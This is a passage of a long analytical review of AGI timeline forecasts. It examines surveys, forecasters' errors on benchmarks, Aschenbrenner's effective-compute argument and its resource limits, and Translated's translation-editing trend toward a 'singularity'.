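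The LEAP panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100, and the median date of 2050 is conditional on that happening. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median would be somewhat later. One commenter on titotal's post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that the baseline scenario in another LEAP question was already so optimistic that the answers were hard to interpret.

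A looser definition makes AGI look imminent. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. But more than half thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

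The most recent individual forecasts are earlier still. Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously. In November his colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast for automated AI researchers forward to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an earlier review of five groups of forecasters, found that all five had shortened their estimates and that none looked especially reliable.

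### Errors about speed and errors about distance

A date for transformative AI extrapolated from a trend depends on how far AI has to go and how fast it is improving. AI can reach a benchmark score early because it is improving faster than forecasters thought or because the test was easier than they thought. Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster expects AI to reach some test score in 2025 and to become transformative in 2061, but a system reaches the score in 2022. The table shows how three explanations for the early result would change the 2061 date.

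| What the forecaster got wrong | New date for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| All AI progress is four times as fast as assumed | 2031 |
| A single discovery delivered three years of progress at once | 2058 |
| The test required less ability than assumed | 2061 |

The same surprise could therefore bring the date forward by thirty years, three years or not at all. It could even justify a later date if a system passes a test that was supposed to indicate broad competence but can't do the work people associated with it, because that shows more progress is needed than the forecaster had assumed.

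The MATH scores allow a rough check, but percentages are a poor scale for it, because an improvement from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd says that overlooking this made his early forecasts too slow. A better scale is the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. Hypermind's forecasters expected the odds to double in the first year, from 0.07 to 0.15, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold, to 1.01. In the second year, when the best score went from 50.3% to 69.6%, the odds rose only 2.3-fold.

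A forecaster who assumed the first year's pace would continue would have predicted about 93% for June 2023. So on MATH the surprise looks more like a single jump than a lasting increase in speed. The contest excluded some higher scores, including an 84.3% published that August for a model that could use a calculator, but even that is well short of 93%.

The surprises of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence that forecasters misjudged the speed of progress. Todd explains that AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and he predicted too little progress on several measures at once. Someone who had assumed the old speed should now expect any milestone on the same path, including transformative AI, to arrive earlier.

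Estimates of the distance between benchmark results and transformative AI are harder to correct because no benchmark measures it. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot survey in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to society if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results. They ran the survey because experts disagreed substantially about what such results would mean. Some expected AI that could automate AI research to transform the economy, while others doubted it. Even if these experts had all predicted every benchmark score correctly, they would still have given different dates for transformative AI.

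In the 2019 survey, researchers who had also answered in 2016 brought forward their forecasts for several near-term milestones, but their combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved back from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant. If the change was real, these researchers had seen faster progress but concluded that there was further to go.

### Which abilities end up in benchmarks

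People design benchmarks around what they can grade easily. A typical one consists of short written questions with definite answers, which are also convenient targets for training. Greg Burnham argues in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* that new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one familiar feature: being text only, short, easy to grade, or made up of tasks that human experts do better than AI. If he is right, rapid progress has occurred mainly on tasks that combine all of these features. A forecast of how soon AI will run a laboratory or a company needs evidence about tasks that lack at least one of them.

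Hassabis says AI systems still lack abilities such as learning continuously from experience, keeping track of information over long tasks, and reasoning consistently. Most benchmarks begin each question afresh, so a system could get nearly every answer right and still be unable to learn a job over several months. AI systems also fall short in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, but notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish in hours or days.

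Some forecasters who expect a benchmark to fall early don't think it will mean much. ForecastBench compares AI systems with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some of those predicting an early AI win thought the test's design made one likely for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the example shows that someone can predict a score accurately without having a reason to expect anything else sooner.

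Scores can also rise because a system has seen the test questions during training, which researchers call contamination, or because developers have trained it for that kind of test. Steinhardt's contest banned training on the test set, and he disqualified a method that had raised the MATH score by about ten points with prohibited training data. The scores he accepted still came partly from targeted work. Minerva had received extra training on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical material, and the 2023 record came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had adapted to mathematics. But targeted training can't explain all of the surprises, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record that year with no special training for the test, and Hypermind's forecasters underestimated that score too.

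Contamination is an even weaker explanation for the results in new mathematics. The Olympiad uses new problems every year, and previously unsolved problems had no answers to leak. But mathematics has an unusual advantage. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. Inc. Russia points out that physics, chemistry and biology often need real experiments, and AI can't shorten the time these take. Progress as fast as in mathematics is therefore most likely in other fields where results are easy to check, such as programming.

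### Why one-sided errors still count

None of these objections explains why forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. If they were merely uncertain, AI systems should have fallen short of their predictions about as often as they exceeded them. In the tournaments and panels described here, adversarial CIFAR-10 is the only AI benchmark on which progress was clearly slower than forecast. The organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the results, so they can't have picked out the surprises afterwards. Forecasters who moved their forecasts earlier last year and this year, and expect to do so again next year, should make that change now.

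This argument is sound for benchmark scores, and forecasters who still expect the old pace should predict faster gains. It is weaker for transformative AI. The benchmarks overlap so much that a dozen surprises may reflect only two or three causes, such as better training on mathematics and the faster trend after 2024. Short-term accuracy also hasn't been a guide to whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk. Those estimates cover more than the arrival of AI, but they were the long-term judgements the organisers had hoped to test.

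Whether a forecast needs this correction also depends on who made it. Many forecasters have already moved their dates earlier. Researchers' median date moved seventeen years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and several prominent forecasters moved theirs again in late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter TheZvi, thought many of the November revisions were overdue responses to evidence that had been public for months. Moving a newly revised date earlier again because the old one was too late would count the same evidence twice. The case for an earlier date is strongest for the LEAP panel's 2050, since its members kept underestimating benchmark progress into 2026, and weakest for company leaders' dates, since their predictions have more often come true late.

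## AGI by 2027 from growth in effective compute: Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He based this forecast on the resources that go into AI systems rather than on their test scores. The ability to do this work is his main definition of AGI, though he also makes the much broader claim that such systems could automate basically every job that people can do remotely.

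Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's Superalignment team and has said that the company dismissed him in spring 2024, as Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. He published the essay that June. Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he invests in AI. He cites how badly forecasters underestimated MATH scores as a reason to trust trend lines over sceptics.

### Counting orders of magnitude

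One order of magnitude is a tenfold increase, so half of one is about 3.2-fold. Aschenbrenner considers three sources of progress:

1. Training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for fifteen years, mainly because companies spent more on it.
2. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about the same factor each year. His best data came from image classifiers built between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, with wider error margins.
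3. "Unhobbling" removes obvious handicaps from a model that already has the underlying ability, for example by letting it reason step by step or use a web browser.

Multiplying the first two gives effective compute, which on these figures grows tenfold a year. Unhobbling can matter just as much. On a set of METR's tasks for AI agents, the basic version of GPT-4 scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later versions with better training and tools scored nearly 40%. But Aschenbrenner found it hard to put such gains on the same scale as the other two, so he left them out of his total.

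He then interpreted the total by comparing it with recent progress. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, training compute rose 3,000- to 10,000-fold, and he credited algorithms with another 10- to 100-fold gain, for a combined increase of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He compared GPT-2's abilities to those of a preschooler, GPT-3's to those of a primary-school child, and GPT-4's to those of a bright high-school student.

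Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, most likely about 5. A second jump of the same size, starting from a model comparable to a bright high-school student, should produce one that outperforms people with PhDs. Unhobbling would turn that model from a chatbot into something like a remote colleague that could work alone for weeks.

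Aschenbrenner's best guess was 100,000-fold growth in effective compute, which takes five years at tenfold a year. Four years would give only 10,000-fold. The forecast has five years if it starts from the end of 2022, the year OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4, and runs to the end of 2027.

### The sum with other rates

The wait is the size of the jump divided by the yearly growth, with both in orders of magnitude:

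years = 5 / (log10(yearly growth in compute) + log10(yearly gain from algorithms))

Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates of fourfold growth from compute and threefold growth from algorithms. Together they give 12-fold growth and a date of August 2027, close to Aschenbrenner's.

The figure for algorithms is the less certain of the two because the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods, so outsiders often rely on prices. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cost of running a model that could answer half of the MATH questions fell about 1,000-fold in under two years. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These numbers don't measure training efficiency, and part of the decline comes from cheaper chips and smaller models. Still,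 they make it hard to rule out a rate well above threefold a year.

The table shows when a jump of five orders of magnitude would finish if it started at the end of 2022. The 60-fold figure is an assumption, chosen because it is well within the range of those price falls.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute stays flat | Compute grows 3.2-fold | Compute grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2039 | 2029 | end of 2027 |
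| 3.2-fold | end of 2032 | end of 2027 | early 2027 |
| 10-fold | end of 2027 | 2026 | 2025 |
| 60-fold | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |

Several of these dates have passed without AGI. If algorithms really improve 60-fold a year, effective compute has already grown by another five orders of magnitude, and that wasn't enough to produce AGI.

The table also exaggerates how much the algorithmic rate matters. Anyone who raises the estimate for recent years should usually raise it for 2019 to 2023 as well, which makes the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 larger. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, that jump was nearly eight orders of magnitude instead of five, so a second jump of the same size would take longer. With compute growing 3.2-fold a year, it would finish in early 2028. The same calculation gives autumn 2028 if algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year and autumn 2027 if they improve 60-fold.

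So a twentyfold disagreement about algorithms moves the date by only about a year, provided the rate of progress has been constant. Cotra's forecast was far more sensitive to her estimate of algorithmic progress because she took her thresholds from biology, and they did not change with that estimate. Aschenbrenner's date depends more on whether progress speeds up or slows down after GPT-4, and on whether AGI is one more jump of the same size away.

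### School ages as a measure of distance

Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with children imperfect but informative. It puts the models in a sensible order, but his argument also depends on the size of the gaps between them, because he assumes that the same growth that took AI from preschooler to high-school student will take it from high-school student to expert researcher.

If we number the preschooler, the primary-school child, the high-school student and the researcher 1, 2, 3 and 4, the last step is the same size as the others. Numbering them 1, 2, 3 and 10 keeps the order but makes the last step much larger. We can't use the test results of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 to choose between these numberings, because none of those models had reached the researcher's level.

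Using ages in years doesn't solve the problem. Aschenbrenner says AI is developing about three times as fast as a child, which roughly fits a rise from age 4 to age 17 in four years. Four more years at that rate would bring it to age 30. Most 30-year-olds can't do AI research, which takes years of study and practice. We therefore can't work out from a researcher's age how much effective compute a model would need to catch up with them.

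If the step to researcher takes ten orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of five, tenfold annual growth reaches it at the end of 2032. Doubling the distance only doubles the wait because the distance is logarithmic, even though the five extra orders of magnitude mean 100,000 times as much effective compute.

GPT-4 also didn't match any single human age. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that it was much better than bright high-school students at some tasks and couldn't do others. He blamed most of the failures on handicaps, such as having no long-term memory and being unable to use a computer properly, and expected developers to remove them, a process he called "unhobbling". His conclusion depends on unhobbling, since a model with a PhD's knowledge but no long-term memory can't do a researcher's job. Yet he gave no yearly rate for it, as he did for his other two sources of progress.

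### Diminishing returns to compute

Ord's "scaling paradox" is that AI has improved impressively over time while the return on each unit of compute has been very poor. He points out that in the scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues, halving a model's prediction error took about a million times as much compute. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Better algorithms might cut the compute needed for every improvement to a third, but each improvement still takes many times more than the one before.

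Aschenbrenner's calculation already allows for this because it counts in orders of magnitude, so each equal step takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before. The objection still matters because somebody has to pay for the steps. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that the field might halve the error once more with another millionfold increase, but that a further halving was probably out of reach.

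Ord also gives the best reason to expect companies to keep paying. The economic value of a model may rise much faster than its technical scores, especially if it can replace a large share of human labour. Further spending could therefore be profitable even if it barely reduces prediction error.

Aschenbrenner agreed that the growth would be temporary. He expected effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude over the decade, with much slower progress afterwards. By then, a training cluster would cost so much that spending could grow little faster than the economy, chip designers would have finished specialising their chips for AI, and most of the talented researchers would already work in the field. If this growth didn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he thought it might be a long way off. Unlike most trend-based forecasts, his includes an estimate of when the trend should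 end, which gives a reason for concentrating the probability of AGI in a single decade.

### Power, chips, data and money

Two months after the essay, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined what might stop training compute from growing fourfold a year. The table lists the resources a developer might have by 2030 and the largest training run each would allow. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.

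| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays in the computation) | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

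Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Power looked likely to run short first. To train Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, Meta used 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The run projected for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer training by a factor of three, for a combined factor of 24. The run would still need about 200 times Meta's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts, about six times what the largest aluminium smelters use.

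Aschenbrenner worried more about data. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and one cleaned-up copy of a large public web archive contained only about 30 trillion. Developers can reuse text, but he cited research that found almost no further benefit after 16 passes. Epoch AI was more optimistic because it counted the whole indexed web, about 500 trillion words, and added images and video. Even so, at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. Aschenbrenner guessed that companies would solve the problem with synthetic data and new training methods, but saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

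Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that moving data begins to limit training at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the compute projected for the 2030 run. Developers might raise this limit by processing more data at once.

These studies leave open whether anyone will pay. Capital spending by the big cloud companies reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Aschenbrenner puts $1 trillion at about 3% of US GDP, so one more tenfold increase would take nearly a third of GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five of the largest spenders were on course, from the third quarter of 2026, to invest more than their operations brought in. They would then need savings, loans or new investors.

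The supply of AI chips was also growing quickly. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needed by the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, and by July Epoch AI put it at tens of gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, had the computing power of 2 million H100s, double the second-quarter figure.

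But annual growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips fell from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold from 2024, according to Epoch AI. The compute used to train leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates. If both rates continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest training run would double every year. That share has some room to grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but training compute can't grow faster than the chip supply for long.

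### What a slowdown would do

The largest training runs may have stopped growing for a time in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's best guess is that no run had used more compute than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February of that year, though it stresses that its uncertainty is very wide. If so, GPT-5, released six months later, used no more training compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 25 times GPT-4's compute, slightly ahead of Aschenbrenner's trend for that date. To stay on that trend, the largest run would need 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026, or four times Grok 4's.

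In Aschenbrenner's scheme, ability rises with the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, so the speed of progress is the sum of the yearly gains from compute and from algorithmic efficiency, both measured in orders of magnitude. If compute stops growing, progress slows by half, and probably by more, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. The next table shows the effect of a slowdown after the end of 2026, assuming that effective compute grew tenfold a year until then.

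| From 2027 onwards | AGI needs 5 orders of magnitude | AGI needs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | end of 2027 | end of 2032 |
| Compute stops growing | end of 2028 | end of 2038 |
| Compute stops and the algorithmic rate halves | end of 2030 | end of 2050 |

Once growth in effective compute slows, forecasters who disagree about how much more of it AGI needs will disagree even more about when AGI will arrive. The slowdown hardly changes the date if AGI needs little more effective compute, but adds decades if it needs much more.

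### Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

The usual reply is that developers have found other ways to use computing power. Measured progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast in 2025, when the largest training runs had apparently stopped growing. Developers were putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at problems. They also gave models more inference-time compute, the computation used while answering.

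Aschenbrenner had expected this. He compared a model's tokens to a person's inner monologue, which he put at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could use well were equivalent to a few minutes of thought, and a model that could use millions would have the equivalent of months. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and to notice their mistakes.

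Aschenbrenner used a study of the board game Hex to estimate how much training a model could make up for by using more compute when it answers. In the study, about 16 times as much compute during play made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. If language models behaved the same way, using 10,000 times more compute on an answer would be worth about 1,000 times more training compute. But research often lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of Hex, so the extra compute could make up for much less training.

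Ord objects that the returns diminish here as well. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line, but Ord notes that the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute. Companies also pay for training only once but pay for inference every time someone uses the model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gave the example of a preview of o3, o1's successor, working on a task that he thought a person would do for less than $5.

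That comparison is less damaging for valuable work. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o, so three million tokens would cost $30. That is very little for several months of thought, if the model can use the tokens well. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that even a $100,000 query could be worth it if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't, though its author doesn't know whether AI works that way.

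Reinforcement learning and longer thinking still need chips. An analysis described in *The Epoch Brief* estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Developers can also make the step from minutes of thinking to months only once. These methods probably explain why progress didn't slow in 2025, but they can't replace growing supplies of computing power indefinitely.

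### The predictions by late 2026

Aschenbrenner made enough dated predictions that we can check his reasoning before 2027 ends. His most accurate predictions were about the size of computing sites. He expected the largest training cluster to have about 100,000 H100 equivalents in 2024, and according to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 reached that number in September 2024. For 2026 he expected about a million H100 equivalents, 1 gigawatt of power and a cost in the tens of billions of dollars. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has about 700,000 H100 equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, at a cost of $35 billion.

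He was also roughly right about total investment, which he put at $500 billion for 2026. At their first-quarter rate, the cloud companies would spend over $600 billion in a year, though some of that has nothing to do with AI. Dubach also credits him with correctly predicting that power would become the main constraint on new data centres and that AI systems would master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

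Revenue grew more slowly than Aschenbrenner predicted. He wrote that OpenAI's revenue was doubling every six months and had reached an annual rate of $2 billion in February 2024. At that pace, the rate would have reached $16 billion in August 2025 and $64 billion in August 2026. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the actual figures were $13 billion and just over $40 billion. Aschenbrenner also extrapolated that one big technology company would have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a forum post whose analysis came mostly from Claude, put the highest figure at $60 billion in March and called revenue his clearest miss. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by July, so his forecast was close for the industry as a whole, though wrong for a single company.

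Aschenbrenner wrongly predicted that open models, which anyone can download and run, would become much less competitive as companies kept their methods secret. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a partly AI-written review, rates this as the only clear failure among eight major predictions. It rates three others as on track and four as undecided.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about ability is harder to judge. In the PDF of his essay, he predicts that machines will outpace "college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, while the version on his website says "many college graduates". AI systems clearly met the weaker prediction, with "many", on written tests. People can still argue about the stronger one because neither version specifies the tasks.

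These successes support his forecast of the inputs much more than his forecast of AGI. When he wrote, companies had already ordered many of the chips and reserved much of the power, and a data centre can open on schedule regardless of what its models can do. His claim that more effective compute will produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job still depends on the comparison with school ages.

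The evidence on that step is mixed. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code but still fails at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. As of early December 2026, about thirteen months remain in the forecast period. Automated AI researchers are still possible by the end of 2027, and some forecasters now expect them. Building a system that could do basically every remote job by then would require much faster progress outside programming and mathematics.

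## The Singularity within seven years, from translators' editing times

Aschenbrenner used school ages because he had no measured value for human level, but Translated, a translation company based in Rome, had one for its forecast. It recorded how long professional translators took to correct machine translations and compared this with the time they need to check a colleague's work. Marco Trombetti, its co-founder and chief executive, presented the trend at a machine translation conference in September 2022. By 2023 the trend had become a news story about a Singularity within seven years.

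### The line and its date

The metric, "Time to Edit", is the time a translator spends checking and correcting a passage, divided by the number of words in it. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* bases the trend on more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelance translators. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). Translated set human level at about 1 second per word because translators take that long to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

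The date follows from a straight line:

- yearly fall: (3.5 − 2) / 7 = 0.214 seconds per word
- time left after 2022: (2 − 1) / 0.214 = 4.7 years

The line therefore reaches 1 second in late 2026 or during 2027. In January 2023, TNW gave an estimate of "around five years", or about 2028, and quoted Trombetti as expecting it "within this decade". The seven years in the headlines probably came from the time then left in the decade.

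MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives a slower decline in editing times, of little more than a tenth of a second a year. At 0.12 seconds a year, they would reach human level in about 2031. But the article's own averages, around 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 in 2022, imply a fall of nearly 0.2 seconds a year.

### Whether the line stays straight

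If the line continued past human level, it would reach zero in 2031, and translators would have to check text without spending any time reading it. Editing times must level off before then, and they may do so above 1 second. A simple curve that levels off has the form:

T = F + (3.5 − F) × r^(year − 2015)

Here T is the editing time, F is the floor it approaches, and r sets how quickly the gap above the floor shrinks. The table compares the straight line with three such curves, all passing through the 2015 and 2022 figures.

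| Curve | Seconds per word in 2017 | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.1 | 2026–27 |
| Floor of 0 seconds | 3.0 | 2030–31 |
| Floor of 0.5 seconds | 3.0 | 2033–34 |
| Floor of 1 second | 2.9 | never |

Translated calls its trend "surprisingly linear", and it has enough data to measure each year's average precisely. But halfway between 2015 and 2022, the three curves are only 4–6% below the line. A gradual change in the texts or the translators could hide a gap that small.

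The company suggests that the line is straight because each further improvement takes exponentially more resources than the last, and resources have grown fast enough to keep up. It cites computing power that doubles every two years, a 6.2% yearly increase in the number of words translated, and the 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Cotra also relied on. If this is right, progress will slow when those resources stop growing so quickly.

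### What goes into the average

Time to Edit is better evidence than was offered for most earlier claims that machines translate as well as people. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the blog of Translated's own translation system, ModernMT, criticises Google's 2016 claim for relying on a small set of news sentences rated by amateurs. Translated's data come from paid work on many kinds of text. Its metric also captures effort that automatic scores miss, such as the time a translator needs to understand a one-character error.

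The company kept only translations into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which all have plenty of training data. It removed sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, because the translator might have been interrupted or the text might have been unusually hard. It also left out jobs for large customers, which made its results look worse, because those customers' customised systems produced translations that needed much less editing than average.

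Another filter removed every sentence that translators left unchanged, so the average covers only sentences with at least one edit. The 1-second threshold, however, is the time for text that needs no edits. Suppose a translator spends 1 second per word on a correct sentence and 3 seconds on one with a mistake. If the machine improves from getting half of its sentences right to nine in ten, the average over all sentences falls from 2 seconds to 1.2, but the filtered average stays at 3. Time to Edit could therefore stay the same despite a large improvement, and it might remain above 1 second even if machines translated as well as the best professionals.

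The translation software also changed, from Google's older statistical system to its neural network and then, from 2018, increasingly to ModernMT. Translated expected editing times to drop suddenly with each major new model, but they didn't, perhaps because translators switched at different times. ModernMT attributes much of the progress to its own system, which learns from translators' corrections, and to the company's efficient workflow. It doubts that public translation systems could easily match this rate. If so, the trend is weak evidence about AI in general.

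The translators may have changed too. Translated chooses them with a ranking program that considers more than 30 factors, including the quality of their past work. Better selection, or more practice at correcting machines, could reduce editing times even if the machine translations didn't improve. Translated replies that the time spent on perfect translations stayed stable and that the finished work contained about as many errors as before. This is good evidence that faster reading doesn't explain the decline, but translators could still have become faster at making corrections, or received easier texts.

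Translated had a commercial interest in the result. It announced the trend with a forecast that demand for machine translation would grow at least a hundredfold, and demand for professional translation tenfold (Translated, 2022). Outsiders can also measure translators' speed. For her doctorate at the University of Manchester, Silvia Terribile analysed 90 million words translated by 879 people for another company, including both human translation and corrected machine output. Her data span only two and a half years, which is short for a trend, but researchers could use a similar study to check the 1-second threshold independently.

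### Translation as a stand-in for general intelligence

Translated argues that language is the hardest problem in AI because a good translation requires an accurate model of the world. A word for "earth", for example, might refer to the planet, farmland or the clay of a tennis court. ModernMT calls translation "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could solve it fully only if it had general intelligence. Trombetti adds that new methods often appear in translation first. Researchers applied the transformer to translation before OpenAI used it in its GPT models.

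An average of 1 second of editing per word, on ordinary text in six languages, is a much lower standard than perfect translation, which may require general intelligence. Trombetti told TNW that his forecast covered the top ten languages "in a context of average complexity". He said machines had already reached human level in some fields and a few languages, and might never do so in some rare ones. General intelligence didn't arrive when machines reached that level in the first few fields, so there is little reason to expect it to arrive when they reach that level in more. Methods from translation can spread to other problems, as the transformer did, but those problems won't necessarily be solved at the same time as translation.

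In *Marco Trombetti*, an interview published by MultiLingual, Trombetti defined the "language singularity" as the point where a professional values a machine's suggestion as much as one from a colleague who knows the full context. He also conceded that the last stretch might be more complex and take more years. The press release, which MultiLingual reprinted as *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022), defined the singularity as the point when AI "will equal human intelligence". This wording turned a forecast about translation into one about intelligence without any additional data.

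### The trend since 2022

Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024) describes the event where the company launched Lara, a language model built for translation. Sold's *Translator aims for singularity* quotes Trombetti as promising that Lara would match human performance and approach 1 second per word the next year, which he called "linguistic singularity". The original trend was slower, at 1.4 seconds per word for 2025 and 1.1 for 2026.

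Trombetti also said Lara made 2.5 errors per thousand words, compared with 4.6 for the average translator and one for a perfect translator. By that measure, Lara was already better than the average professional, although he didn't expect it to reach human editing times until the following year. The date when machines match people therefore depends on the metric and on which people they are compared with.

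Translated appears not to have published a newer average to compare with the 2 seconds of 2022. According to its *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025), Trombetti gave a talk in December 2025 on the limits of AI, in which he discussed how to measure progress towards the singularity from translators' review effort and why recent improvements were slowing even as models grew larger and more expensive. Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025* reports that he blamed the models' architecture rather than a shortage of data or computing power. His account is more consistent with a curve that levels off than with a straight line.

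The company's marketing has been more optimistic. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, an undated article, still describes a linear decline and says the singularity is approaching rapidly. Its *Time to Edit (TTE)* places the "singularity in translation" at the point where editing time approaches zero, instead of 1 second. *Lara 3 Overview* (July 2026) claimed the largest improvement between generations in the system's history, citing a blind test in which professional translators compared Lara 3 with Google, DeepL and general-purpose AI models. Such a test can show which system translates best, but it doesn't measure how long the translations take to correct.

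### How the story changed in the press

TNW's early report included the editing times and Trombetti's limits on languages and difficulty, and it called his definition of the singularity questionable. PC Gamer's later article, *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*, which credits *Popular Mechanics* for the story, omits the editing times and the restriction to certain languages. It describes the singularity as the point when humans become essentially obsolete, although Translated's own announcement had said that machines "won't ever replace humans". The article says the singularity will probably follow once machines translate as well as people, but the writer doubts that progress in language can predict such an event.

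Trombetti said machines were "not that far from closing the gap" with human translators. ProPakistani inserted "[achieving singularity]" after those words, so the quotation appeared to be about the Singularity.

OKdiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (March 2026) shortened the forecast wait but presented the 2022 editing time of about 2 seconds as current. If that figure were current, editing times wouldn't have improved for more than three years, and the trend behind the headline would have ended.

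### AIMultiple's ten thousand predictions

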